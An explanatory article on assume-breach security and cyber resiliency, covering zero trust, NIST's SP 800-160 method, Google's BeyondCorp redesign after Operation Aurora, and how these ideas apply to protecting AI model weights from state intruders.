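# Assume-breach security and cyber resiliency against state intruders

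## What it means to assume a breach

To assume a breach is to design and run a network as if a capable adversary already had a foothold inside it. The older approach, perimeter defense, concentrates on the boundary between an organization's machines and the internet and largely trusts whatever is inside. Defenders who assume a breach still guard the boundary, but they expect it to fail at some point, so they put much of their effort into limiting what an intruder can reach, finding the intruder, and keeping the organization running in the meantime. These abilities fall under the broader term cyber resiliency, which the US standards institute NIST defines as the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks and compromises.

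### One intrusion, stage by stage

A hypothetical company makes industrial sensors. It has sixty laptops, a payroll server, a backup server, a file server with the designs for its next product, and a gateway that staff use to connect from home. Another server, the domain controller, stores accounts and passwords and controls who can log in to what. A firewall separates these machines from the internet, but any machine inside the firewall can connect to any other.

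Of the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025, 32 percent began with software flaws and 11 percent with deceptive telephone calls, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). At the sensor company, a caller who claims to be from the IT help desk persuades a bookkeeper to install a program. The firewall blocks connections that strangers open from outside, so it does not stop the program from connecting out from the bookkeeper's laptop. An assume-breach design does not prevent the installation either, but it limits in advance what the laptop may reach, and it sends a record of the new program to a monitoring server that the laptop cannot alter.

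The intruder collects the bookkeeper's password from the laptop, along with that of a technician who logged in last week to fix a printer and whose login details stayed in memory. On a network that relies on its perimeter for defense, a valid password is often enough, whichever machine it comes from. *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes an alternative architecture in which the network checks the user, device and permissions for every request, even one from inside the network. A correct password from an unknown device fails that check, and the network logs the attempt. The NSA concedes that an intruder who works through the bookkeeper's own laptop can pass as both the user and the device. Only the limits on what the bookkeeper is allowed to do then protect the company.

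The next stage is lateral movement, the intruder's progress from the first compromised machine to others. The intruder lists every machine on the sensor company's open network, tries the technician's password on each, and soon reads the product designs. Security engineers use the term blast radius for everything an intruder can reach or damage from one compromised machine, account or key. The blast radius of one laptop here is the whole network of sixty-five machines. Segmentation shrinks the blast radius by dividing the network into parts so that access to one does not give access to the others. Suppose the company puts its six accounting laptops and the payroll server in their own segment, and accepts technicians' logins only from two dedicated machines. The technician's password then does not work from the bookkeeper's laptop, whose blast radius falls to seven machines, still including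 the payroll server.

That count holds only while the intruder stays off the systems that enforce the divisions. Whoever controls the domain controller can become an administrator everywhere, and permission checks then let the intruder through. In cloud services, the equivalent is the identity provider, which confirms who a user or program is and issues signed tokens that other systems accept. An intruder who steals the secret signing key can forge those tokens. Microsoft's Azure Active Directory, one such provider, handled 30 billion logins a day for 200,000 companies, according to 2021 figures in *Decreasing Attacker Dwell Time in Azure Active Directory*. Domain controllers and identity providers are part of the control plane, the systems that can configure or command many other machines at once. The control plane also includes the software that runs many virtual machines on one physical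 computer. Kutscher recommends the strictest access limits for this software because attackers have used it to disable every virtual machine it hosts.

An intruder whose only foothold is the bookkeeper's laptop loses access when the laptop is replaced. To achieve persistence, the intruder adds an account with a dull name and hides a second program on the remote-access gateway. Kutscher describes espionage groups that plant backdoors on gateways and routers, where the usual detection software does not run. One of these backdoors, BRICKSTORM, routinely survives reboots and standard clean-up. A perimeter design handles this badly because the gateway is part of the perimeter. In an assume-breach design, the company logs and inspects every configuration change, so the new account at least leaves a trace that someone might question.

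Logs have to cover the dwell time, which is the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. BRICKSTORM intrusions have lasted nearly 400 days, but many organizations delete their logs after 90 days. Those organizations may find the intruder and still not know how the intrusion began or what damage it did.

The hidden programs get their instructions by contacting a server that the intruder controls. The company's firewall lets this traffic out because staff need the web. An assume-breach design blocks outgoing traffic by default, so the backup server can contact only the one address from which it fetches updates. The NSA expects such a rule to block an intruder's remote commands in most cases. It works best on servers, because they need to contact far fewer outside addresses than laptops do.

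Exfiltration, the removal of stolen data, comes last, and in firewall traffic it resembles any other large upload. A company that assumes a breach gives the file server no route to the internet, raises an alarm when an accounting user opens engineering files, and may set an egress limit, a hard cap on how much data can leave a set of machines in a given time. According to the NSA, some compromise still happens with these measures in place, but it does less damage and defenders find it sooner. The NSA's examples, like the sensor company, are based on reasoning about a well-built network, not measurements from a real one.

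### Where the doctrine came from

*No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010) gave zero trust its name. The title mocks an old saying that a network should be like an M&M, with a hard shell and a soft center. Firewalls of the time had one port labeled "trusted" and another labeled "untrusted", and Kindervag, an analyst at the research company Forrester, wanted both labeled "untrusted". He argued that organizations should secure access to every resource wherever the request comes from, give each user the least access the job requires, and inspect and log all traffic, including internal traffic.

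Kindervag's main example was an insider. Philip Cummings worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to the credit bureaus, and he sold access to credit reports. He left the job in 2000, but a laptop he had prepared let his partners keep downloading reports until 2002. The US government estimated that they stole about 30,000 identities. None of the bureaus noticed, and a customer, Ford Motor Credit, discovered the scheme. The case is good evidence that being inside the network is little reason to trust someone. It doesn't show that the proposed model would have caught Cummings, and Kindervag had no trial of the model to report. Google, which had suffered an intrusion in 2009, later removed its trusted internal network.

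Three months after Kindervag's paper, Debora Plunkett, head of the NSA directorate that protects national security networks, publicly endorsed the same premise. She spoke at a forum on 16 December 2010, according to eWeek, and Fox News quoted her as saying, "There's no such thing as 'secure' any more." She said that the most sophisticated adversaries would go unnoticed and that the agency had to build its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in". WikiLeaks had just begun to release some 250,000 US diplomatic cables, an example of a breach, although the suspect was an insider, an Army private. The view was older than her speech. The Gartner analyst John Pescatore told eWeek that the NSA had long distrusted any hardware or software it had not built and sealed itself, which by then included much of what it used.

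Microsoft made this premise a routine exercise for its cloud. Its *Red Teaming* (2014) described an "Assume Breach" strategy in which a red team of the company's own staff attacks and a blue team defends. According to Microsoft, the attacks run against live production systems without warning to the engineers who operate them, but the red team leaves customers' data alone and afterwards tells the defenders everything it did. The exercises are partly meant to find new holes, but Microsoft's *Understand application penetration testing* also gives high priority to whether the defenders notice a compromise quickly enough and whether they can evict the attacker. iTnews' *At Microsoft, red and blue hacker teams battle to control infrastructure* reported that one measure was "mean time to pwnage", the average time the attackers need to take control.

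By 2021 the NSA was recommending zero trust for all critical national security networks, with "assume breach" as one of three guiding principles. It defined the principle as operating on the assumption that an adversary "already has presence within the environment", and concluded that access should be refused by default. Executive Order 14028 made zero trust mandatory for federal agencies. The NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) sorts 152 activities, 91 of them needed for the basic target level, into five phases and presents them as an addition to perimeter defenses. Keeping administrators committed may be harder than completing the activities. In 2021 the NSA warned that administrators may tire of refusing access by default and of always supposing that a breach is under way, and that most of the benefit is lost if they do.

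### What sets a state intruder apart

A state intruder is a hacking group that works for a government and has the money and patience to stay in a network for months or years. RAND, a US research organization, grades attackers by the people, time and money they can commit to one operation. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that a criminal syndicate can commit roughly ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million. A standard operation by a leading state takes about a hundred people, a year and up to $10 million, and the most capable states can each run more than a hundred of these annually. For the few operations it cares about most, a state can commit a thousand people, several years and $1 billion. These categories are rough, but the gaps between them are so wide that the imprecision hardly matters.

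The clearest difference in the record is time. Kutscher reports that the median dwell time was 14 days across all of Mandiant's 2025 investigations and 122 days for espionage. These figures leave out intrusions that nobody has found, so the true median for espionage is probably longer. Criminals, meanwhile, have sped up. In 2022 a gang that broke into a network typically took more than eight hours to hand it over to a second gang, which might then encrypt the victim's files for ransom. In 2025 the handover took 22 seconds.

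A state can also afford zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the software's maker has not yet identified or patched. Kutscher puts the first attack on a flaw at an average of seven days before its patch is released. Prompt updating, the standard advice for defending a perimeter, cannot help during that week.

The last difference is that criminals have to make money from their access, and the most common ways of doing so reveal the intrusion. A ransom note, for example, ends the dwell time. A government that wants to read a ministry's mail or keep its access for a later crisis gains nothing by revealing itself, so defenders have to find the intruder without that help. In 2025, victims were the first to detect the intrusion in 52 percent of Mandiant's cases and learned of it from someone else in the rest.

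### Why model weights are a test of the doctrine

A modern AI model is essentially a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers. Training runs huge amounts of data through the formula and gradually changes the numbers until the outputs are good. The final numbers, called the model weights, are stored in files that anyone with access can copy.

Model weights are expensive to produce. RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. The developer's restrictions and monitoring do not carry over to the copy. A stolen weight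 file is usable at once, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast this with a stolen training method, which is worth little to a thief without the data, engineers and computers to apply it.

The sensor company can recover from most of its losses by resetting passwords, replacing a signing key or rebuilding servers from backups. The assume-breach doctrine relies on such remedies, so its adherents can tolerate an intruder for a while and count early discovery as a success. But the theft of model weights is an irreversible disclosure, because no one can make them secret again once a copy is out. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one such leak, and arguably two, among the most capable models of their time, citing examples from Meta and Mistral.

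Even a short dwell time can be long enough to steal a model's weights. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes, which is plausible given that RAND put frontier models in the terabytes in 2024. Copying them over a 100-megabit-per-second line would take about 44 hours. An intruder who goes undetected for the median 122 days could copy them at 1.5 megabits per second, roughly the traffic of one video call. A security team that cuts detection time from 122 days to ten has done very well by ordinary standards but may still have lost the model.

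The size of a model's weights helps the defender. An employee can memorize a training trick, but two terabytes of weights have to leave through a cable or on a drive, and the owner can keep all copies on a few closely watched machines. But a company that sells access to its model cannot simply disconnect all of those machines, because its inference servers need the weights to answer users' requests. RAND, which developed a five-level security scale for this problem, judged in 2024 that protecting an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers was not yet feasible.

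## NIST's method for designing systems that keep working under attack

NIST publishes a general method for designing systems that, like inference servers, have to stay online even when a state intruder may already be on the network. Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, which engineers usually cite as SP 800-160 Volume 2, Revision 1. They assume a breach and add that an organization can rarely be certain it has removed a sophisticated adversary, who may return in any case. In some situations, they write, the best available result is to slow the intruder's lateral movement long enough for the organization to complete its primary mission.

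The mission is whatever the organization needs its systems for, such as delivering electricity or flying aircraft. The method's main purpose is to keep the mission going, and secrecy is one concern among several. This matters for model weights because a measure that keeps a service running may do nothing to keep the weights secret, and some such measures make them easier to steal.

The method's structure comes from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. In *Cyber Resiliency Engineering Framework*, Bodeau and Graubart (2011) argued that engineers have to deliberately build in resilience to cyberattack. Both later wrote the NIST version with Ross, keeping MITRE's arrangement of goals, objectives and techniques.

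### Goals and objectives

The four goals, anticipate, withstand, recover and adapt, come from NIST's definition of cyber resiliency. To anticipate is to stay prepared, with plans for attacks and for newly discovered flaws. To withstand is to continue essential functions during an attack, which a system can do even if nobody has noticed the attack. To recover is to restore functions during and after the attack. The hard part is deciding how far to trust what has been restored, since an intruder may use the confusion to plant a new foothold. To adapt is to change the organization's functions or the systems that support them as technology and threats change.

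The level below the goals has eight objectives, which engineers restate in terms of their own system. Before an attack, the organization should prevent or avoid it where possible and prepare realistic responses. During an attack, the system should continue essential functions and constrain the damage. Afterwards, the organization should reconstitute as much as it can. Over the longer term, it should transform its working procedures and re-architect its systems to cope better next time. The eighth objective, understand, supports the others by requiring an up-to-date picture of what depends on what and which resources may be in trouble.

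At the hypothetical sensor company, "continue" might mean that staff still get paid while an intruder is in the payroll segment of the network, and "constrain" might mean that the intruder cannot open the product designs. Ross and colleagues apply the constrain objective specifically to critical or high-value assets, including those holding sensitive information, so it naturally covers model weights.

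### The fourteen techniques

Four of the techniques limit what an intruder can reach or do. Segmentation separates parts of the system by how critical and trustworthy they are, throughout the system and not only at its edge. Privilege Restriction limits what each user or machine may do, and can take into account the circumstances of a request. Realignment fits the system to the mission's needs, for example by removing functions the mission can do without. Coordinated Protection makes an intruder overcome several safeguards in turn, and includes checking that they do not interfere with one another.

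Redundancy and Diversity keep work going when something breaks. Redundancy supplies protected spares of critical resources, and Diversity makes the spares differ so that one flaw does not disable them all. The two belong together because malware that has compromised a main server can also compromise a backup server of the same design. Backup servers also need protection, since an intruder may choose to plant malware on them.

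Another four techniques make an intruder's knowledge or foothold expire, or make that knowledge false from the start. Non-Persistence keeps a resource only for as long as someone needs it, or replaces it at intervals from a trusted copy, which removes malware. Dynamic Positioning spreads functions and data across several machines or moves them around. Unpredictability always works through another technique, adding random changes such as varying when resources move. Deception misleads the intruder or hides important assets. Unpredictability and Deception are the only two of the fourteen that make sense solely against people, since, as Ross and colleagues point out, there is no need to mislead a natural hazard such as a hurricane. The other twelve also help with fires, floods and breakdowns.

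The remaining techniques help defenders understand what is happening and act on it. Analytic Monitoring collects and examines signs of trouble across the system. Contextual Awareness relates those signs to the functions that depend on each part. Substantiated Integrity checks critical parts for corruption, and Adaptive Response changes the system to manage the risk.

Many of these ideas come from safety engineering and need changes to work against an opponent. A checksum, for example, is a short number that a computer calculates from a file so that a later calculation will reveal accidental damage. But an intruder can alter the file and recalculate the checksum to match. Ross and colleagues therefore call for a cryptographic checksum with a digital signature, which the intruder cannot forge without the signing key.

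The techniques break down into 50 more specific approaches. No system can use all of them, and some interfere with each other. Segmentation can block monitoring. Non-Persistence and Dynamic Positioning make it harder for defenders to know the state of their own network. Using Redundancy and Diversity together resists attacks well but enlarges the attack surface, the set of points where an intruder can try to get in.

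### Measures that work on an unseen intruder

A system that responds only to alarms leaves a patient intruder undisturbed until one goes off. Ross and colleagues therefore separate measures that depend on detection from those that do not. Eight techniques work without detection: Coordinated Protection, Deception, Diversity, Non-Persistence, Realignment, Redundancy, Substantiated Integrity and Unpredictability. For example, a nightly rebuild removes ordinary malware whether or not anyone suspected it was there.

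Three techniques include both measures that need no alarm and measures that respond to a threat. Predefined segmentation uses boundaries that engineers fix in advance, while dynamic segmentation isolates a machine in response to a warning or a suspicion. Privilege Restriction includes standing limits on each account and permissions that change with the level of threat. Dynamic Positioning includes splitting data across machines in advance and moving resources away from trouble.

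Analytic Monitoring and Contextual Awareness are forms of detection, and Adaptive Response needs something to respond to. Ross and colleagues count Substantiated Integrity among the techniques that do not depend on detection, but its checks can also reveal an intruder's changes. Deception can also serve both purposes, because a decoy can waste an intruder's time without the defender noticing or set off an alarm. Later experiments with professional attackers tested these uses.

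Measures that don't depend on detecting an intruder can still fail. If an intruder corrupts the trusted copy used to rebuild a system, each rebuild restores the intruder's access. An intruder who controls the administrators' machines may be able to change the segment boundaries. Ross and colleagues also describe implants in firmware, the low-level code that starts a machine before its operating system loads. Reinstalling the operating system would not necessarily remove them.

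### Choosing measures by their effect on the intruder

Appendix F names six main effects a security measure can have on an adversary. It can redirect an attack toward something less valuable, preclude an action so that it doesn't work at all, or impede the action by making it slower or more expensive. It can also detect the action, limit the harm, or expose the intruder's methods, which defenders can then use or share.

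Ross and colleagues advise engineers to seek the widest range of effects they can, because an engagement with a state intruder may last for years and the intruder will change methods. They compare this to a sports team whose players can fill several positions. However, the effect labels are little guide to a defense's strength. A network of decoys and a full set of intrusion detection systems are both labeled "detect", although they may differ greatly in how much they catch.

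### A small inference service, worked through the five steps

Chapter 3 of the NIST publication describes how to apply these ideas in a five-step analysis: understand the context, establish a baseline, analyze the system, define and analyze alternatives, and recommend a plan. For example, a company could apply the steps to a service with three inference servers, a key store and an administrators' network.

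Understanding the context covers how the system came about, how it fits together, what people use it for and who threatens it. In this example, each server has a full copy of the model weights, encrypted on disk. When a server starts, it fetches the decryption key from the key store and loads the decrypted weights into memory. Administrators manage the servers and the key store from a dedicated network. One server can carry the essential load if the other two fail. The company wants to keep answering requests and to keep the weights secret. Its adversary is a state intruder who wants a copy of the weights and would prefer to avoid detection.

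To establish the baseline, engineers record what the system can already do and where it falls short. Suppose all three servers run the same software, any administrator can log in to every machine, and the key store releases its key to anyone with an administrator's password. The company might rate itself high on "continue" and low on "constrain", using the scale from "very low" to "very high" that Ross and colleagues suggest for a first assessment.

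Analyzing the system means examining it twice, once for what the mission needs and once from an attacker's point of view. The mission depends on the key store, because no server can restart without it. An attacker would target the administrators' network, from which one password gives access to everything, or the memory of any one server, where the weights are already decrypted.

Keeping a copy of the weights on each of three servers makes the service harder to stop but the weights easier to steal. Suppose an intruder has a 10 percent chance of taking over each server in a given year, and that the three chances are independent. To stop the service, the intruder must take over all three servers, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. To steal the weights, the intruder needs only one server, and the probability of taking over at least one is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), or 27.1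 percent.

Suppose instead that the servers are identical, so any flaw that lets an intruder into one lets the intruder into all three. The chances of an outage and of theft are then both 10 percent. Making the servers different therefore cuts the risk of an outage a hundredfold but nearly triples the risk of theft. Real chances would fall between these extremes, since even servers with different software share an administrators' network.

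Fragmentation, which splits data across machines, reverses the figures. If each of the three servers holds a third of the weights, a thief has to take over all three, which has a 0.1 percent chance under the same assumption of independence. But an intruder can now stop the service by disabling any one of them, and the chance of that is 27.1 percent.

Defining alternatives is the step at which the company compares measures like these. The table marks what each would do for the two aims.

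| Technique | Measure | Keeps the service running? | Keeps the weights secret? | Main effect on the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Three servers, each with all the weights | Yes | No, more copies to steal | Limit (outages only) |
| Diversity | Different software on each server | Yes | No, more flaws to try | Impede (outages only) |
| Segmentation, predefined | Servers can send data only to the gateway that returns answers | Helps against sabotage | Yes, while the boundary holds | Impede, limit |
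| Privilege Restriction | Two administrators must approve any access to the key store | Helps against sabotage, slows repairs | Yes, against theft of the key | Preclude, impede |
| Substantiated Integrity | The key store checks a server's signed software before releasing the key | Yes, if the checks work reliably | Yes, against altered software | Detect, preclude |
| Non-Persistence | Each server gets a fresh installation daily, one server at a time | Yes | Partly, by cutting a theft short | Limit |
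| Deception | A fake key store holds a key that opens nothing | No | Partly, by wasting time | Redirect, expose |
| Analytic Monitoring | A separate machine records key requests and outgoing data | Helps diagnose faults | Only if someone acts in time | Detect |
| Adaptive Response | Defenders cut off a suspect server | Yes, on the other two | Only before the copy leaves | Limit |

Several of the entries for secrecy depend on time. With a daily rebuild, an intruder making the 44-hour transfer calculated earlier would copy just over half of the weights before being cut off, and would have to break in again for the rest. But the spare servers can speed up the theft, because an intruder who controls all three servers can copy a different third of the weights from each. With a separate 100-megabit line for each server, that takes about 15 hours.

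In the last step, the engineers combine measures into a plan and look for conflicts. The company might start with segmentation and the two-administrator rule, since they protect the weights even if no one has detected the intruder. Signed software checks and daily rebuilds could follow. Before each rebuild, the server has to send its logs elsewhere, or the rebuild will destroy evidence of an intrusion. Ross and colleagues also tell engineers to check whether each proposal creates a new way to attack the system. This plan does, because the machine that holds the trusted copy of the server software becomes a target. A second key store would prevent an outage if the first failed, but it would also give the intruder a second place to look for the key.

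The company would probably put off Diversity and Fragmentation until it had decided whether an outage or a theft would be worse. An outage would clearly be worse for a hospital's patient monitors, but for model weights the answer depends on who the customers are and how much harm a stolen copy could do. NIST leaves that judgment to the organization.

### The same techniques for protecting sensitive information

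Ross and colleagues distinguish cyber resiliency, which supports the mission, from zero trust, which focuses on preventing unauthorized access to data and services. They call Segmentation and Privilege Restriction essential to zero trust. In the worked example, these two techniques protect secrecy more than the spare servers do.

NIST applies the techniques to controlled unclassified information in a companion publication, SP 800-172. Such information is sensitive but unclassified, and law or government policy requires its holders to protect it. Much of it is on the computers of contractors and universities. I-Connect007's *NIST Offers Tools to Help Defend Against State-Sponsored Hackers* reported on the first edition, from February 2021. NIST built that edition on three layers: an architecture that resists penetration, operations that limit damage, and cyber resiliency.

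The current edition, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026), replaced the previous one in May 2026. NIST numbered it Revision 3 to match SP 800-171, the basic requirements it supplements. According to NIST, the revision expands the requirements for access control, network segmentation, asset management and supply chains. It also links the requirements to the protection strategies and adversary effects in SP 800-160, so a reader can see how each requirement should affect an intruder.

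An engineer who follows SP 800-160 first asks which functions have to continue, but a federal agency that applies SP 800-172 starts with information that belongs to a critical program or a high-value asset. The requirements in NIST's September 2025 draft cover every component that processes, stores, transmits or protects this information.

For the inference service, that rule would cover all three servers, because they process the weights, and the key store, because it protects them. It would also cover the administrators' network, because it helps protect the other components by controlling their settings. Each spare server is another machine to defend, and the segment boundaries depend on where the weights can go. The measures in the table stay the same, but their order of priority now depends on the second of the two aims.

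NIST wrote the requirements to protect the integrity and availability of the information as well as its secrecy, so an agency may still ask for backups. A contractor has to meet only the requirements that an agency writes into its contract. Agencies choose these according to their needs and risk assessments, and NIST does not expect them to select the whole set. The requirements would not ordinarily apply to a company's own commercial model, but its engineers could still use them.

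### Evidence and measurement

Ross and colleagues support the method mostly with engineering analysis. In Appendix F, they compare their techniques with ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of known attack methods, and assess the potential effect of each technique. Designers can use this analysis to find known attacks that a design does not counter, but not to determine how often the design would defeat a state intruder in practice.

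A direct test would be difficult. Researchers would need to compare organizations that face similar adversaries, and they would miss any intrusion that nobody had discovered. Better monitoring finds more intrusions, so a well-built network might look worse than a neglected one. The method is also flexible. Ross and colleagues accept that two architectures can be equally resilient while providing "radically different capabilities", so researchers could not look for the same single feature in every organization.

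MITRE's engineers have worked for years on how to measure cyber resiliency. Bodeau and Graubart's *Cyber Resilience Metrics* (2016) described a growing demand for ways to compare designs and track improvement. *Cyber Resiliency Metrics Catalog*, by Bodeau, Graubart and colleagues, later collected nearly 500 representative metrics. MITRE also developed a scoring method, which Active Cyber's *Measuring the Cyber Resiliency of OT and IT Systems* describes as a simple relative measure. A relative score can help a company choose between two versions of its service, but it does not give the probability that either will survive an attack.

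Bodeau, Graubart and colleagues, who designed such scores, warn in *Cyber Resiliency Metrics and Scoring in Practice* that analysis and metrics are sensitive to a wide variety of assumptions about the system, its use and its threats. For the inference service, changing the single assumption that the three servers fail independently raised the calculated chance of theft from 10 percent to 27.1 percent, even though each server was just as secure. The US Air Force was also concerned about the difficulty of measuring resiliency and had RAND (2020) develop measures that could inform decisions about buying weapon systems.

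Ross and colleagues list sample metrics, many of which describe the defenders' own activity, such as the time needed to install a patch, the percentage of resources with backups and the time since the last exercise. These are easy to count, and a poor result is a useful warning, but a good result is less informative because an organization can patch quickly and rehearse often while an intruder uses a route that nobody has considered.

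Continuity metrics have another weakness when the danger is theft. One sample metric is how long a function performs below an acceptable level. If an intruder copied the weights from one inference server without disrupting service, the company would score perfectly. Ross and colleagues recognize that exfiltration may disrupt nothing until defenders discover it and take machines offline. The percentage of sensitive data that is encrypted could also mislead, because the company could report 100 percent for its disks while the intruder read the decrypted weights from memory.

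Ross and colleagues also suggest measuring how long an adversary takes to move laterally through a system before and after a design change. This measure is closer to what the owner of a secret needs to know. They note that engineers typically use models, laboratories or test ranges, not systems in operation, to gather metrics for comparing designs, so the result still depends on how well the test attackers imitate real ones. For the inference service, the company could have a red team start on the administrators' network and time how long it takes to reach the decrypted weights.

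## Google's removal of the trusted internal network after the 2009 intrusion

Google began rebuilding its corporate network around Segmentation and Privilege Restriction years before NIST published its method, which includes both ideas. Google had recently suffered an intrusion of the kind the method is meant for.

### Operation Aurora

In mid-December 2009, Google detected an attack from China on its corporate systems. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) reported that the intruders stole intellectual property but did not specify what they took. Google also had evidence that a main goal was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The intruders apparently reached only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and account details such as the creation date, but not the text of any email. The same campaign, which became known as Operation Aurora, targeted at least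 twenty other large companies in fields from finance to chemicals.

Google did not publicly blame the Chinese government for the intrusion. Andy Ellis, a former security chief at the internet company Akamai, points to leaked diplomatic cables that attributed it to government operatives and hackers they had recruited.

Google's statement does not explain how the intruders moved from one machine to another. The clearest account of lateral movement comes from Akamai, another target. Ellis (2019) writes in *9 Years After* that the attackers compromised a domain administrator's account and could then enter any system they wanted. Ellis considers Akamai lucky because the attackers reached the system they were after, but the data they were looking for did not exist.

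Aurora was probably one of several causes of Google's redesign, though how much it contributed is less clear. iTnews' *Google's plan to kill the corporate network* reported that the attack led Google to restrict Windows PCs to staff with a business case for one. *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a page from outside Google, traces the redesign itself to Aurora. Google (2019) doesn't mention the attack and gives other reasons, including remote work, smartphones, contractors, cloud services and concern about relying on a perimeter alone.

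### One request through BeyondCorp

Google calls the redesign BeyondCorp. Before it, employees outside the office used a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that places a distant laptop on the internal network. From there, the laptop could connect directly to company servers. Ward and Beyer (2014) explain the replacement in *BeyondCorp* by following an engineer who opens an internal application for reviewing source code.

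Some checks take place before the engineer requests anything. Google keeps an inventory of every device it manages. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes this inventory as combining more than 15 data sources and taking in about three million changes a day. A program assigns each laptop a trust tier based on dozens of facts, such as whether its disk is encrypted and its security patches are current. A laptop that lacks a critical patch may be limited to the services that repair it, and one reported stolen can lose all access.

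Each managed laptop also has a device certificate, a digital credential that identifies it. Google issues the certificate only if the inventory has a correct record of the device. If a security chip holds the secret half of the credential, an intruder cannot copy that half to another computer. The certificate grants no access by itself, but Google uses it to find the device's inventory record.

In a Google office, the engineer's laptop presents its certificate when it joins the network. The network then assigns the laptop to an unprivileged segment that reaches the internet and a few basic services. Strict filters separate this segment from the rest of Google's network, so the engineer has no more access at headquarters than in a coffee shop.

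The application's address is public and leads to the access proxy, an internet-facing gateway in front of Google's internal applications. The laptop presents its certificate to the proxy. Since the user hasn't signed in yet, the proxy redirects the browser to the single sign-on system, part of Google's identity provider. The engineer enters a password and a second proof of identity, and receives a short-lived token.

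At the proxy, a program called the access control engine decides whether to allow the request. It checks that the user belongs to the engineering group and has a high enough trust level, and that the device is managed, in good standing, and in a high enough trust tier. If any check fails, the engine denies the request. It repeats the checks on every request, so a laptop can lose access during the working day.

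The proxy then removes the user's credential from an approved request before forwarding the request to the application, so that a compromised application cannot reuse the credential (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016, *BeyondCorp Part III*). The proxy enforces broad company rules, and the application can add finer ones, such as who may change a particular file. The proxy also logs each request with the user and device behind it, so investigators can find these records in one place.

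### Which stages of the attack this blocks

Akamai's account of Aurora, in which the attackers gained free access across the company through lateral movement, allows a rough test of BeyondCorp. An administrator's stolen password would not be enough on an intruder's own computer, which has no valid device certificate, and the intruder would also need the second proof of identity. An intruder on an employee's laptop could no longer connect directly to every server from the office network.

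An intruder who works through the engineer's own laptop passes all four of BeyondCorp's checks, a weakness that the NSA also concedes in zero trust. Ellis, whose company followed a similar path, says that such an intruder now gets only the tools and services available to that employee. This is a large improvement when the employee is a payroll clerk, but it may be a small one when the employee is an engineer who works on the most valuable files.

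The systems that decide access also become more valuable targets. Cittadini and colleagues argue that Google would keep control even if it lost the key that signs device certificates, because a new certificate is not trusted until the inventory lists the device. The inventory is therefore part of the control plane, as is the sign-on system. Intruders later forged sign-on tokens at other organizations, showing how much depends on that system.

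The most concrete published result is the speed of one response. When plugins bundled with the Chrome browser had an exploitable flaw, Google wrote one rule that sent every outdated copy of Chrome to a page of update instructions. The rule was in force across the company within 30 minutes. Google's papers otherwise report measurements of the migration, not of the attacks it stopped. Osborn and colleagues "believe" that BeyondCorp substantially improved security, but they don't compare intrusions before and after the change.

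### How long the migration took

By 2011 Google had decided that its old model was a problem, and it needed several years just to put most of the basics in place. *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google took years to make the office network recognize device certificates everywhere, and several more before the network could use trust tiers from the inventory.

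Google moved employees' computers to the unprivileged network gradually, first simulating it on each computer. The simulation software initially only logged traffic that the new rules would block. If more than 99.99 percent of a computer's traffic complied over 30 days, the software began blocking the rest. After another 30 days without trouble, the computer was ready to move. Once Google had put its browser-based applications behind the access proxy, it moved more than half of its computers this way within a year.

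The remaining cases took much longer. Some purchased software could not present a certificate or needed a direct connection to a server. Google let full-time employees grant themselves exceptions from a list of known problem tasks, which kept them on the old privileged network. *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* (Gonçalves, O'Malley and colleagues, 2023) reports that management support then waned and that the exempt groups grew, some to thousands of users. These groups included people in financial operations and physical security.

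Google also left openings in the new network. One allowed SSH, a protocol for controlling another computer remotely, to run directly across corporate networks. An intruder could use such a connection for lateral movement, and one with an employee's account could presumably have requested an exception. Google eventually closed the SSH opening, but in June 2023, twelve years after it had decided to change, it was still moving the last VPN users to other systems.

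### The same checks between machines

BeyondCorp controls employees' access to company applications. The mailboxes that the Aurora intruders wanted are in data centers, where programs constantly request data from other programs. Google's design for these machines, BeyondProd, uses microsegmentation, which gives each program its own boundary, much smaller than a conventional network segment. A program is not trusted just because it is on the same network as the program it contacts.

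Google Cloud, in a description from May 2024, explains how a request for a user's data passes through the design. Suppose the user opens a mailbox. The request reaches a front-end program, which confirms the user's identity with a central service and receives a short-lived ticket naming the user. The front end then asks a storage program for the messages and passes on the ticket. Before it answers, the storage program checks four things:

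- the front end has a valid certificate;
- the front end's service identity, its own credential as a program, has permission to make this kind of request;
- the ticket is valid;
- the user named in the ticket may see the data.

The service identity also depends on the machine and the code. A machine can unlock its credential only after its startup software passes a digital signature check. Google's central controller gives service identities only to programs on machines that have passed. Before a program can run, a check of its provenance, the record of where it came from, verifies that a second engineer reviewed the code and that Google's dedicated build system produced the program.

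An intruder who takes over a calendar program therefore cannot use it to request mailboxes, because the mail storage program will refuse the calendar's identity. The intruder also cannot easily start a new program with the mail service's identity. The mail front end is a weaker point because it has permission to request mailboxes and receives real tickets. An intruder there could probably read the mail of users who log in during the intrusion. Google Cloud adds that some parts of its infrastructure do not use all of these technologies.

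A company could guard model weights in the same way. Its storage system would release them only to a version of the inference program that a second engineer had reviewed, running on a machine that had started with approved software. This would stop an intruder elsewhere in the data center from fetching the weights. But the inference program has to read the weights, so an intruder who takes it over can read them too. An intruder who controls the build system or the central controller might also be able to create a program that passes every check.

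### Linwei Ding and the limits of authorization

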